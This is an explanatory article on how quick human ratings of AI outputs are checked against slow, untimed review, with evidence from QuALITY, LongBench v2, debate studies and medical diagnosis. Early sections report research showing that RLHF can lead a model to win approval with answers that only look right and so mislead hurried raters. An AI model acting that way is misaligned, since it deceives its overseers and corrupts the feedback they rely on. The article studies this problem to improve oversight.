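# Slow, unrestricted review as the standard for judging quick human ratings

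## What is being compared when slow review checks quick ratings?

One person has three minutes to decide whether an AI system's answer to a question about a 5,000-word story is right. Another person gets the same question and answer, plus the whole story and an hour to read it. When the two disagree, researchers usually count the second person's verdict as correct and the first person's as an error.

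Many studies of human feedback to AI systems rely on this kind of comparison. The person with three minutes is a quick rater, someone who judges an output with limited time, access or tools. The person with the hour does a slow review, which means judging the same output with no binding time limit, and usually with the full source, a way to test the output, or both. The story takes 20 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. The quick rater can read about a seventh of it and has to guess where the relevant passage is, while the slow reviewer could read it three times.

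Three minutes is a realistic time limit for a quick rating. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) set that limit in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* for answers about long passages from QuALITY, a reading dataset. Commercial limits vary. Google's contract raters have had between 60 seconds and several minutes per task, according to Search Engine Land's *Google search quality raters shift focus to chatbot response rating*. In a Guardian report that casilli.fr reproduced in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025), a rater on Google's Gemini models recalled that her time to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words fell from 30 minutes to 15. Google replied that such ratings help it measure its systems but do not directly affect its models, according to Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*. So not every quick rating is used for training, but a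 rating used only to evaluate a product can still mislead its developer.

### How ratings train a model

A language model that has only been trained on large amounts of text can give unhelpful, misleading or unsafe replies. The usual remedy is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which the philosopher Steve Coyne describes in four steps in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026). First, people rank several outputs by some criterion, such as harmlessness. Second, where several people judged the same output, the developer combines their rankings, for instance by majority. Third, the developer trains a separate model, the reward model, on the rankings so that it can score any output. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

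*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that the reward model stands in for the raters because human ratings are costly, slow and inconsistent. But people still supply the judgments that it imitates. According to internal documents that Cox (2026) describes in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, contractors at OpenAI read a real user's prompt, summarise what the user seems to want, and rate and critique a set of generated replies. Companies usually repeat this process. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes production systems in which developers keep updating both the preference data and the reward model, so raters' habitual mistakes can enter again at each round.

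A widely used formula, the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, connects scores with choices. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give it in a form equivalent to this one, where r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same question:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores give each answer a 50% probability of being chosen, and a one-point lead raises that to about 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. Suppose that answer A is wrong but quotes a plausible line from the story, that answer B is right but clumsy, and that 60 of 100 three-minute raters choose A. Those choices alone put A ahead by ln(60/40), or about 0.41 points. The calculation doesn't use the story. The reward model must also score answers that no rater has seen, so it may learn to reward features that answers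 like A share, such as a confident quotation.

In the last step, the developer maximises the average score minus a penalty that grows as the language model moves away from its earlier version. Liu and colleagues explain that without this penalty, the language model may exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of improving. The penalty does not help separate true answers from plausible ones.

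Wen and colleagues therefore distinguish an output's correctness from its approval by a human under time pressure, and both from the score given by the automatic stand-in. Training raises the automatic score, but the developer wants correctness. This is often harmless because right answers also tend to look right, so a model that learns to please the rater also learns to be right. But when a quick rater approves wrong answers, the model can gain reward for answers that only look right, even if nobody intended to deceive. Finding out whether models do this in practice requires an experiment, and the experiment needs a judgment of correctness that doesn't come from the quick raters.

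### The judge under test and the standard

Medicine has terms for this kind of comparison. To find out how often a new blood test is wrong, researchers have to establish by other means which patients have the disease. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), a checklist for reporting such studies, calls the test under evaluation the index test. The reference standard is the best available method for establishing whether a patient has the condition. The checklist reserves "gold standard" for a reference standard free of error.

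In AI feedback, the quick rater is the index test and slow review is the reference standard, the verdict that a study treats as correct when it scores another judge. An item's gold label is the single answer that the reference standard records for it. The word "gold" is unfortunate because it describes the label's role in scoring and doesn't guarantee its accuracy. Medical usage is also loose; for example, the HTA Glossary, a dictionary of health technology assessment, lists "gold standard" as a synonym for "reference standard".

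Gold labels come from quite different procedures. For QuALITY, three to five readers without a time limit settled each answer. For the programming problems that Wen and colleagues used, a program counts as correct if it passes all of a problem's tests. People wrote these tests, 34 per problem on average, without time pressure. Sometimes the developers write the labels themselves. Coyne observes that agreement with such labels shows how well a rater reproduces the developers' judgments, which is reasonable to want but is not the same as being right. According to Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks*, most researchers use only one to five raters per item and assume that this is enough to find a single correct answer.

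The medical distinction matters because the index test and the reference standard can go wrong independently. QUADAS-3, a 2026 tool for assessing studies of test accuracy, therefore has separate domains for the index test and the target condition. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) explains that errors in the reference standard bias the estimate of the test's accuracy. AI feedback is in one respect worse off than the blood test, because the slow reviewer is another human reader and may misread the same ambiguous sentence that the quick rater did, whereas a tissue sample and a blood test will often fail for unrelated reasons.

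### Counting the errors

As a hypothetical example, suppose slow reviewers judge 60 of 100 outputs right and 40 wrong, and a quick rater then accepts or rejects each one.

| | Right, by slow review | Wrong, by slow review | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Quick rater accepts | 51 | 16 | 67 |
| Quick rater rejects | 9 | 24 | 33 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The error rate is the share of all outputs on which the quick rater disagrees with the reference standard (9 plus 16 out of 100, or 25%). The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that the rater accepts as right (16 of 40, or 40%). The false negative rate is the share of right outputs that the rater rejects (9 of 60, or 15%).

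These fractions have different denominators, and people mix them up. A false positive rate of 40% means that 40% of the wrong outputs were approved. The share of approved outputs that are wrong is 16 of 67, about 24%. Here acceptance is the positive result, as it is for Wen and colleagues, but a study designed to detect flaws could count a flaw as the positive result and call the same 16 oversights false negatives.

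The approval rate alone is a poor guide to a rater's accuracy, because wrong approvals and wrong rejections can offset each other. In the table, the rater approves 67 outputs when 60 are right. If the rater had wrongly rejected 16 right outputs instead of 9, approvals would have totaled exactly 60, and a developer who looked only at the totals would have seen perfect agreement despite 32 errors.

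The error rate also depends on how many of the outputs are wrong. If the same rater judges 20 right outputs and 80 wrong ones, with the same false positive and false negative rates as before, the result is 32 false positives and 3 false negatives. The error rate is then 35%, although the rater is no worse. A false positive rate from one study also may not hold in another. Bossuyt and colleagues warn that the corresponding measures for a medical test vary with the patients who take it. For raters, the rate can vary with the kind of error, since someone who catches nearly every wrong name may miss most fabricated quotations.

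The table omits the slow reviewers' own error rate, which the scoring method sets at zero. If a slow reviewer misread the story and the quick rater did not, the table counts the mistake as the quick rater's.

### Six differences between the quick and the slow arm

A slow review may relax the limits on time, on what the judge may consult, and on tools. It often also changes who judges, how they are paid, and what question they have to answer. The examples below are typical but not exhaustive.

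| What differs | Quick rater | Slow reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Three minutes | An hour, or no limit |
| Access | Selected quotations | The whole story, or the web |
| Tools | Reads a program | Runs the program on many tests |
| Judge | A contractor from a general pool | A specialist, or one of the researchers |
| Pay | An hourly wage | A bonus for each correct verdict |
| Question | Which of two answers is better? | Is this answer right? |

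In real work, the limits on quick raters tend to occur together. When Google's contractors rated Bard, the company's chatbot before Gemini, they sometimes had as little as three minutes, according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*. For one task they received a question, the chatbot's response, and a few AI-generated sentences with sources. Google also told them that a rigorous fact check was unnecessary. If a slow reviewer overturned one of those ratings, the reason might be more time, better sources, or an instruction to check the facts.

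Quick raters sometimes have tools too. Wen and colleagues gave their programming raters ten minutes and let them write and run their own test cases. In that comparison, both the quick and the slow review involve running the program. They differ in how many tests are run and how carefully the tests were written.

Expertise can matter more than time. A chemist with three minutes may well judge an answer about chemistry better than a layman with an hour. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, Google's raters could once skip prompts that required expertise they lacked, but the company later told its contractor GlobalLogic to stop allowing this. If the slow reviewers are specialists, the comparison is then partly between experts and non-experts.

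Pay can affect how willing raters are to commit to a verdict. Wen and colleagues paid their reading raters $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for an incorrect one. In programming, they paid $9 for a correct verdict and $1 for an incorrect one at full confidence, $4 and $2 at 75% confidence, and a flat $2 for "unsure". A rater who tosses a coin and claims to be certain therefore earns $5 on average, compared with $2 for answering "unsure". The researchers meant to discourage "unsure" and say that nobody should read the confidence figures as true probabilities. A contractor on an hourly wage has no such reason to commit, and may have a reason to hurry. In a survey of 160 American data workers for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report from the Communications Workers of America union, more than half of those who had an estimated time per task felt it was often too short for accurate work.

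Differences in the question each person is answering are the easiest to overlook. Under the OpenAI guide that Cox saw, replies should grasp the user's intent, help accurately, and read as clear, natural and suitably warm. A contractor who prefers a warm reply with a small error to a cold reply without one may have followed the guide correctly. If a slow reviewer then marks the same replies for accuracy alone, the contractor's choice will look like a mistake, but more time would not have prevented it. Coyne makes the related point that wording matters, because asking which output best fits company policy calls for a different kind of judgment from asking whether an output is true.

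### Why the gap does not measure time

Researchers could test the 40 wrong outputs from the earlier example under both time limits and both kinds of access, in every combination, while keeping the people, the pay and the question the same. Each cell shows how many wrong outputs raters accept, and these numbers are also invented.

| | Selected quotations | Whole story |
|---|---:|---:|
| Three minutes | 16 | 14 |
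| One hour | 12 | 2 |

The effect of extra time depends on how much of the story raters can read. Giving them an hour instead of three minutes removes only four errors when they have nothing but quotations, since an hour spent on the wrong excerpts is of limited use, but it removes twelve when they have the whole story. Similarly, access to the whole story removes two errors for a rater with three minutes and ten for a rater with an hour. Even a study that tested all four combinations would therefore not give a single figure for what time contributes. A study that compared only three minutes with quotations against one hour with the whole story would find that acceptances fell from 16 to 2, and its readers might wrongly attribute all 14 errors to haste.

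A study that runs only the two extreme cells cannot show whether the extra time helped. It would also find 16 and 2 if three-minute raters with the whole story accepted just two wrong outputs, perhaps because a search box let them go straight to the right paragraph. In that case the extra time would add nothing once raters had the story, and a developer could keep the three-minute limit and supply the text. If extra time helped even with the whole story, the developer should supply the story and pay for longer sessions too. Adding the remaining four differences, at two settings each, makes 64 possible combinations, and a study with one quick arm and one slow arm observes only two of them.

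## How does untimed reading produce the answer key for long documents?

QuALITY (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), the dataset Wen and colleagues used for their three-minute ratings, has 6,737 multiple-choice questions about stories and articles of roughly 1,500 to 6,000 words. Pang, Parrish and colleagues collected answers to every question both from people who saw the passage for less than a minute and from people who could read all of it. Several debate studies have since reused the questions, along with any mistakes in the answer key.

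### From passage to gold label

Pang and colleagues hired 22 freelance writers, half of whom had taught English or literature. For each passage, two writers each wrote ten questions with four options and marked the right answers. Writers earned $12.50 per passage, plus $1.20 for every question that careful readers found clear and answered as the writer had, but that most hurried readers got wrong. This gave them a financial reason to write questions that slow readers would answer better than quick readers.

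Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, then tested the questions. Of the 148 people who took a qualifying test, 45 passed, and Pang and colleagues invited all 45 to do both the quick and the slow reading. A difference in expertise is therefore unlikely to explain the gap between the quick and slow results.

In the quick test, called speed validation, readers could study the question and its options for as long as they liked. They then pressed a button to see the passage for 40 seconds, enough time to skim or search for a keyword. The passage then disappeared, and they had five seconds to choose an answer. Five people did this for each question, and running out of time counted as a wrong answer. Readers got 48.2% of the writers' questions right. They also got 83.8% of a set of deliberately easy questions right, so most of them were trying.

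In untimed validation, people read the whole passage and then answered all 20 questions. They also judged whether each question had a single best answer. Three people did this for each question meant for training models, and five for each question meant for testing them.

The gold label is the answer that gets more than half of the votes, including one from the question's writer. With three readers, an answer needs three of the four votes, so the readers can overrule the writer only if they all pick the same alternative. With five readers, four must pick the same alternative. The gold label differs from the writer's answer on 274 of the 7,620 questions collected, or about 4%. Pang and colleagues dropped 883 questions that had no majority answer or that most readers thought were ambiguous or unanswerable, leaving 6,737.

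A question counts as hard if most of its five speed readers got it wrong. The 3,360 hard questions, 49.9% of the dataset, make up QuALITY-HARD.

### What "untimed" cost

| | Speed validation | Untimed validation |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the passage | 40 seconds | No limit |
| Questions per session | 10, on different passages | 20, on one passage |
| Length of session | 11–12 minutes | 50–60 minutes |
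| Average time per question | About 70 seconds | 2.5–3 minutes |
| Bonus | $0.20 per correct answer | $0.50 per answer that matches the majority |

The untimed readers spent three minutes or less per question, including the time to read the passage and answer three extra questions about the quality of each item. Wen and colleagues' quick raters had about as long for each answer.

The untimed readers could answer 20 questions from one full reading of a passage. An average passage is about 3,900 words, which takes about 16 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. That works out to about 47 seconds of reading per question, close to the 40 seconds the speed readers got. But the speed readers had a new passage for each question and never reached the end of one.

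The short time per question therefore depends on asking many questions about the same text. A careful verdict on a single answer about a passage would take around 18 minutes, 16 for reading and two for the question. A developer who can't spend that long on every rating could give each rater 20 answers about the same document, which would probably capture much of the benefit.

### Would other careful readers give the same answers?

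Pang and colleagues took 367 questions on 20 passages and gave each question to three people who had not worked on its passage before. The majority answer matched the gold label on 93.5% of all questions, 97.0% of easy ones and 89.1% of hard ones. It differed from the gold label on 24 questions, about 18 of them hard.

Pang and colleagues treat the 93.5% as human accuracy, which assumes that the key is right in all 24 cases. But the key could be wrong in some of them, or a question could have two defensible answers. If the new readers were right in half of the 24 cases, their accuracy would be 96.7% and the key would be wrong on about 3% of the questions.

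Individual readers agreed less than these majorities suggest. Pang and colleagues report a median Krippendorff's alpha of 0.71 per passage. Alpha compares how often people actually disagree with how often they would disagree by chance:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

If all four options are equally common, two random answers differ 75% of the time. An alpha of 0.71 then means that two untimed readers chose different answers about 22% of the time (0.29 × 75%), so a single careful reader would be a much less reliable reference standard than the vote.

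Some of the agreement also comes from how the researchers managed the readers. If someone disagreed with the writers on at least 40% of a passage's questions, the researchers discarded that person's answers and had somebody else redo the passage. They also removed 11 people for low accuracy. The 40% rule is reasonable, since a person who disagrees with eight answers out of 20 has most likely misread the story. But it also gives the writers more influence over the key than their single vote suggests, and it could discard an unusual reading that happened to be right along with the careless ones. The bonus has a similar problem, because a reader who notices a subtle point but expects everyone else to miss it earns more by giving the answer they expect the others to choose.

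How much the answer key relies on agreement among readers depends on the question. Pang and colleagues sorted a sample of 500 questions by the reasoning they seemed to need, and about 28% involved interpretation or symbolism. One example asks how a character named Meredith feels about the rest of the crew. If the story never states the answer, the agreement of careful readers is probably the best evidence available. For a question about where a spaceship was heading, a reader can usually point to the line that settles it.

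### Choosing questions because quick readers failed them

Five speed readers are too few to establish that a question is hard. Suppose that each of them has a 60% chance of getting some question right, independently of the others. The majority is wrong if at most two of the five are right, and the binomial formula gives the probability:

0.4⁵ + 5 × 0.6 × 0.4⁴ + 10 × 0.6² × 0.4³ ≈ 0.010 + 0.077 + 0.230 ≈ 0.32

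A question that quick readers get right 60% of the time still has a 32% chance of landing in the hard set, so about 317 out of 1,000 such questions would. The original five readers would have been right only 34% of the time on those 317, because the researchers selected questions those readers did badly on. New readers given the same 45 seconds would get 60%. If slow readers get 90%, their lead over the original readers would be 56 points, but the real gap between slow and quick reading would be 30.

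This also means that the 49.9% figure alone is weak evidence that some questions are harder than others. If every question in QuALITY were equally difficult and each speed reader had a 48.2% chance of answering correctly, the same rule would still put 53% of the questions in the hard set.

The label reflects more than luck, though, because the new untimed readers did noticeably worse on the hard questions than on the others. So did models, which had no part in the selection. Pang and colleagues' best system scored 55.4% on the whole test set and 46.1% on its hard questions. Even without the passage, the same underlying model did worse on hard questions (38.2%, against 43.3% overall), so part of the difficulty must come from the wording of the questions and options, and more reading time may not help with that.

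Practice also affected whether a question was labeled "hard". Speed readers' accuracy rose from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last, probably because they got better at searching. If we treat all the questions within a round as equally difficult, a question's chance of being labeled "hard" fell from 69% to 35% over the same rounds.

Questions with a wrong answer in the key tend to end up in the hard set, because quick readers who answer them correctly get marked wrong. This may explain part of the lower agreement on hard questions.

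A study that recruits new quick raters for QuALITY-HARD avoids the inflated gap, because their errors weren't used to choose the questions. Its results still apply only to questions that hurried readers tend to get wrong, so a developer can't assume the same error rate for ordinary user requests.

### Longer documents and hurried experts

QuALITY's method takes much more time as documents get longer. Reading all 381 of its passages once takes about 100 hours. *LongBench v2* (Bai, Tu and colleagues, 2024) has 503 multiple-choice questions about documents that average 104,000 words. Reading each document once would take about 3,500 hours, and a majority vote would take several times that.

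Bai and colleagues gave each question to one reviewer. They describe the reviewers as experts, and chose them by field and year of study from a pool of students and graduates. Reviewers could search the document, and could answer "I don't know" after 15 minutes, which happened on 8% of the questions. They scored 53.7%, where guessing would give 25%. A person can read about 3,750 words in 15 minutes, or 7% of the median document, and the median reviewer took less than ten minutes in 19 of the 20 types of task. Reviewers also earned a flat fee per review, so they had little reason to keep reading. The 53.7% therefore measures how well people answer after a quick search of the document, though it is often treated as human performance in general.

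The selection problem is stronger here. Bai and colleagues sent a question back to be made harder if a reviewer answered it correctly within three minutes. They classed a question as hard only if at least two of three AI models failed it and the reviewer couldn't solve it within ten minutes. Human accuracy is therefore 100% on the easy questions and 25.1% on the hard ones, and neither figure is a good measure of how well people read.

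The question's writer supplies the key. After attempting a question, the reviewer saw the writer's answer and supporting evidence, and decided whether the answer was correct. Reviewers rejected only 4% of submissions for a wrong answer, although their own attempts did not match the key almost half the time. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, found something similar with AA-LCR, a set of 100 questions on document collections of about 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Its testers typically got 40% to 60% right on the first attempt, but mostly agreed with the official answers after seeing them.

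Some answers are hard to find but easy to confirm, such as a clause on page 300 of a contract, and a hurried reviewer with the page reference can judge them well. But a reviewer who sees only the writer's evidence will not find the passage on page 400 that contradicts it. QuALITY's readers were better able to catch that kind of mistake because they had read the whole text and voted on an answer of their own. Bai and colleagues checked 70 of their questions themselves and found 68 fully correct, from which they estimate an error rate of around 3%. With a sample that small, the true rate could be close to 10%. They also checked the answers against the writers' evidence, so they may have missed the same contradictions.

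Errors of this size do occur. In *MMLongBench-Doc-V2*, Zhang (2026) changed 106 of the 1,082 entries in another long-document test. One answer key gave the change in Amazon's allowance for returned goods as 60.3% when it should have been -60.3%. In 38 cases Zhang changed the question, often because the document supported more than one reading. Zhang found the errors by checking questions that an AI system had answered confidently but was marked wrong on, so the list doesn't give an error rate for the whole test.

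Newer tests use AI systems to look for such mistakes in advance. In *LongBench Pro* (2026), two people check each answer independently, using a list of models' answers to help them notice omissions, and an expert settles disputes. In *LongHarness Bench*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) build some of the answers into the documents, for example by making exactly 15 of 700 memos contradict the rest. No one has to read the memos to know the answer, but the method only works for documents made for the purpose.

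Current models beat people working quickly on several of these tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro leads the *LongBench v2* leaderboard, which dates from 2025, with 63.3%, about ten points above the reviewers. On AA-LCR, the best score was 69% in August 2025, and Kimi K3 leads the revised version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-LCR v1.1*, with 88.7%. In the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), people who went through each file once scored 78.6% on Word documents and 45.9% on Excel files. Claude Opus 4.7 beat them by about 13 points on Word, and GPT-5.5 Thinking beat them by about 27 on Excel.

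None of these human scores comes from a group that had read the documents in full, so they don't show that models read better than careful humans. QuALITY has such a score, but its leaderboard stops in September 2024, when the best system had 83.1% against the readers' 93.5%. If a newer model scored 95%, it would agree with the key more often than the fresh readers did, and someone would have to reread the stories to find out whether the remaining 5% were the model's mistakes.

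## How much does extra time change verdicts by itself?

QuALITY compares readers who had 45 seconds with readers who could take as long as they liked. Most developers have to choose a limit between those two, so they need to know whether a second minute, or a tenth minute, would improve their raters' verdicts.

### From 60 seconds to 120

Debate is a proposed way to help people judge answers they can't easily check. Each answer gets an advocate, and the person decides who is right. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues tested a simple version in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022). They gave 194 Mechanical Turk workers 90 seconds with a QuALITY passage of about 5,000 words. The workers chose between the right answer and a wrong one that had fooled most hurried readers, or that most careful readers had named as the most tempting. They could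 study the question for as long as they liked before starting the timer, and they had another 30 seconds to decide after the passage disappeared.

On some questions the judges had only the passage. On others they also had short quotations supporting each answer, and on the rest they had the quotations plus a written argument for each answer. Freelance writers supplied the quotations and arguments. They had good reason to make the wrong answers convincing, because they earned five times as much when a judge chose a wrong answer as when a judge chose a right one.

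In about half of the questions, the wrong answer had tempted both hurried and careful readers. On those questions, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the passage alone, 73.3% with quotations, and 71.7% with quotations and arguments, where guessing would give 50%. The quotations helped a little, but adding arguments didn't help further.

Parrish and colleagues first tested different time limits on a smaller group of judges. They started at 60 seconds, then moved half of the questions to 90 because several judges said they couldn't finish the arguments. In the last round, half of the questions had a 90-second limit and half had 120. Accuracy hardly changed. In their discussion, they write that judges were slightly less accurate at 120 seconds than at 90, but in an appendix they describe small increases with longer limits, mostly for judges who had only the passage. Either way, the differences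 are too small to support a claim in either direction. Practice may also have raised accuracy at the longer limits, which came in later rounds. In the main study, judges improved by about four points between their first ten questions and their last ten.

Most judges in the main study didn't use all of their 90 seconds. The median was 69 seconds with the passage alone, 54 with quotations, and 57 with quotations and arguments. Judges who took longer on average were no more accurate, but this is weak evidence about how extra time would affect any one judge, because a slow reader may need 80 seconds to learn what a fast reader learns in 50.

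The pilots don't rule out an effect of time on verdicts about long passages. At 250 words a minute, a judge reads 5% of a 5,000-word passage in 60 seconds and 10% in 120. Suppose that the decisive lines are equally likely to be anywhere in the passage, that judges who reach them always answer correctly, and that other judges are right 65% of the time. Doubling the limit then raises accuracy from 66.8% to 68.5%, a difference that a pilot could easily miss. With 20 minutes, every judge would finish the passage and answer correctly.

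### A limit that most judges would not reach

In a follow-up that added a round of counter-arguments, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), the same group raised the limit to five minutes. They based it on how long people took in a pilot, for which they hired 32 freelancers and kept the more accurate half. Those 16 took a median of 73 seconds to judge the first set of material and 117 seconds when they could then open the passage. A quarter of their judgments took longer than 101 seconds at the first stage, and a quarter took longer than 195 seconds with the passage. These two times add up to just under five minutes.

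In the main task, judges with the passage and quotations were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.1%, and they abstained on the rest. With arguments, they were right 72.8% of the time, and 72.2% after also reading the counter-arguments. Excluding abstentions, accuracy was about 81% with quotations and 78% with the first arguments.

That is better than the 90-second judges did, but the longer limit may not be the reason. The new judges were chosen for their accuracy, and they could abstain when they weren't sure. Changing the bonuses also had a large effect, even with the same time limit. When Parrish and colleagues made abstaining pay better unless a judge was at least 75% sure, the share of right answers in the quotations condition fell from 74.8% to 63.3%, and the share of wrong answers fell from 17.1% to 13.7%.

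The pilot times also show that people with several minutes available may not use them. Someone who closes the passage after 117 seconds has had time to read about 490 words, and raising the limit from five minutes to an hour would not help that judge. QuALITY's untimed readers were slow because they had to read the whole passage and answer 20 questions about it. A developer who wants careful ratings probably needs a similar requirement as well as a generous limit.

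### Fifteen times as long per slide

The largest increase in time comes from medicine. CAMELYON16, a competition that ended in 2016, tested programs that detect whether breast cancer has spread to the lymph nodes. To compare the programs with people, the organisers had pathologists examine 129 slides of lymph node tissue, 49 of which contained metastases (tumours that had spread from the breast).

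Eleven pathologists had a flexible two-hour limit, which the organisers considered a realistic pace for routine work. They took a median of 120 minutes. Another pathologist had no limit and took about 30 hours.

| | Eleven pathologists | One pathologist |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average time per slide | 56 seconds | 14 minutes |
| Slides with metastases identified (sensitivity) | 62.8% | 93.8% |
| Slides without metastases cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.7% |

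A pathologist who passes a cancerous slide as normal makes the same kind of mistake as a quick rater who approves a wrong answer. The quick panel missed 37.2% of the cancerous slides, and the slow pathologist missed 6.2%. The slow pathologist did not raise more false alarms than the panel, so the improvement did not come simply from calling more slides suspicious.

Nearly all of the room for improvement was in small metastases. At a minute per slide, the panel identified 92.9% of the slides with a metastasis at least 2 millimetres across, but only 38.3% of those whose largest metastasis was smaller than that. An average panel member missed about 18 cancerous slides, and about 17 of those had only small metastases. Even the best member missed 37.1% of the slides with only small metastases.

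CAMELYON16 also had an independent check, which QuALITY lacks. For difficult slides and all slides that looked normal, the organisers used a stain that marks tumour cells. Against this standard, the slow pathologist still missed 27.6% of the individual metastases. The score for whole slides is much better because finding one metastasis is enough to classify a slide correctly, even if the pathologist misses others. Similarly, a slow reviewer may rightly reject an AI-written report after finding one mistake and never notice the rest.

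It isn't clear how much of the 31-point difference in sensitivity is due to time. The slow arm was a single pathologist with more than ten years' experience, including at least two with digitised slides. The panel included a trainee, and only three of its members had a special interest in breast pathology. The panel used microscopes, while the slow pathologist used a computer screen at high magnification. The slow pathologist also had to mark every metastasis, which forces a reader to cover the whole slide, whereas the panel only had to say how likely a slide was to contain any. In Dutch hospitals, slides that look normal get the stain anyway, so the panel may have been used to moving on quickly.

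These differences could explain much of the gap. But time very likely played a role too, since nobody can search a whole slide at high magnification in 56 seconds. If time explained the entire gap, the slow pathologist would have spent 28 extra hours to find about 15 more cancerous slides, or nearly two hours for each.

### Do slower radiologists find more?

CT colonography is a scan of the bowel in which radiologists look for polyps, growths that can turn into cancer. *Computed tomographic colonography* (Obaro, Plumb and colleagues, 2019) examined the records of 5,191 scans that seven radiologists had read at two British hospitals. Radiologists who spent longer on scans they judged normal found more polyps in their other scans. A 16% increase in reading time went with a 1% increase in the detection rate, apparently meaning one percentage point. That would be a fairly large difference, because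 doctors later confirmed a polyp or cancer in only 10.3% of the scans. Reading time had no clear relation to the share of positive reports that proved correct.

Obaro and colleagues estimated reading time from the gap between signing off one report and the next, discarding gaps under 5 minutes or over an hour as implausible. Speed alone may not explain the result, because the slower of the seven radiologists may be more conscientious or may happen to see patients with more polyps. Radiologists at one of the two hospitals averaged 17.4 minutes on a normal scan, against 34.6 minutes at the other, yet the faster hospital had the higher detection rate (12.2% against 9.5%). Obaro and colleagues therefore compared each radiologist's speed with the average at the same hospital, but seven radiologists are still too few to separate the effect of time from everything else.

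The order of the scans had a clearer effect. Radiologists found a confirmed polyp or cancer in 12.3% of the first scans they read in a day, but in only 7.6% of the fifth and later ones. Those at the faster hospital also sped up during the day, from about 20 minutes a scan to 16. Those at the slower hospital kept the same pace, but Obaro and colleagues report that detection declined there too. So an extra minute may improve a verdict less late in a long session than at the start, which is a problem for anyone who plans to get careful verdicts by having raters work for hours.

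The best evidence that speed itself causes misses is laboratory work that Obaro and colleagues cite. When radiologists move faster through a three-dimensional view of the bowel, they see less of its surface and find fewer polyps. Skipping parts of the slide in the same way would also explain why the CAMELYON16 panel did so badly on small tumours, since large tumours are visible even to someone who skips most of the slide.

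### Recent experiments with AI outputs

Images are a convenient test because the researchers know which ones are fake. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025) showed people real photographs and AI-generated images with a randomly assigned time limit of 1, 5, 10 or 20 seconds, or no limit. The experiment collected about 750,000 judgments from 50,000 people. Accuracy on real photographs stopped improving at 5 seconds, while accuracy on AI-generated images kept rising and reached 82% at 20 seconds.

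A generated picture of a crowd may have one distorted hand that takes time to find. A real photograph has no such flaw, so a longer look helps less. CAMELYON16 showed the same asymmetry, with a large difference on cancerous slides and almost none on healthy ones. Kamali and colleagues had chosen images that didn't look fake at first glance, so the benefit of a longer look would probably be smaller for ordinary generated images.

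In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) randomly gave 393 people either 10 or 30 minutes with seven documents about a company that had contaminated a town's water. Each participant wrote an essay on whether the city council should accept the company's settlement offer. They then rated each document's relevance, trustworthiness and stance, and judged whether eight statements about the facts were right.

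Among people who had no AI help, increasing the time from 10 to 30 minutes raised accuracy modestly, from 36.9% to 45.3% on the document ratings and from 50.0% to 57.9% on the factual statements. Essay scores, which mostly counted valid arguments and references to the documents, more than doubled, from 2.75 to 5.76. The extra time seems to have helped people write a case much more than it helped them judge whether a source was trustworthy or a statement was true. But they made these judgments from memory, without access to the documents, and a rater who can still look things up might benefit more.

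Other participants could use a chatbot that had all seven documents. For those who had it throughout, the longer limit raised essay scores only from 3.49 to 4.71, and they added few arguments that the chatbot had not already supplied. Slow review of AI outputs could have the same problem, since the reviewer usually starts from the AI's answer. But extra time does not always help less when a chatbot is available. This group's accuracy on the factual statements rose by about nine points, at least as much as it did without the chatbot.

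A short delay can help if it comes at the right moment. In an experiment in *Adjust for Trust* (2025), users who reported high trust in an AI system were more accurate when they had to wait ten seconds between seeing its recommendation and making a final decision. Showing users with low trust a ten-second message that the AI was "thinking" before the recommendation appeared did not help. During the delay that helped, users already had a recommendation to think about, although they may also have taken the delay as a hint to be careful.

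### Why records of time can mislead

Many studies only record how long people take, which makes their results harder to interpret. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 online workers check emissions figures against tables from company reports. The researchers presented the figures as the work of an AI system but had planted the errors themselves. Workers spent an average of 55 seconds on a verdict, whether it was right or wrong, and their total time had almost no correlation with their accuracy.

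When Beck and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity, attitudes to AI and the experimental conditions, slower workers were more accurate. They accepted fewer wrong figures but also rejected more correct ones. Similarly, in *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who deliberated longer rejected more of both the good and the bad advice from an AI system.

This pattern could mean that longer deliberation makes people more suspicious without making them better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. If a rater judges 50 right and 50 wrong outputs, and an extra minute leads them to reject ten more of each, the number of errors stays the same. But the false positive rate falls by 20 points, so a study that reported only that rate would make the extra minute look very useful. CAMELYON16 is more convincing partly because the slow pathologist's specificity was no lower than the panel's.

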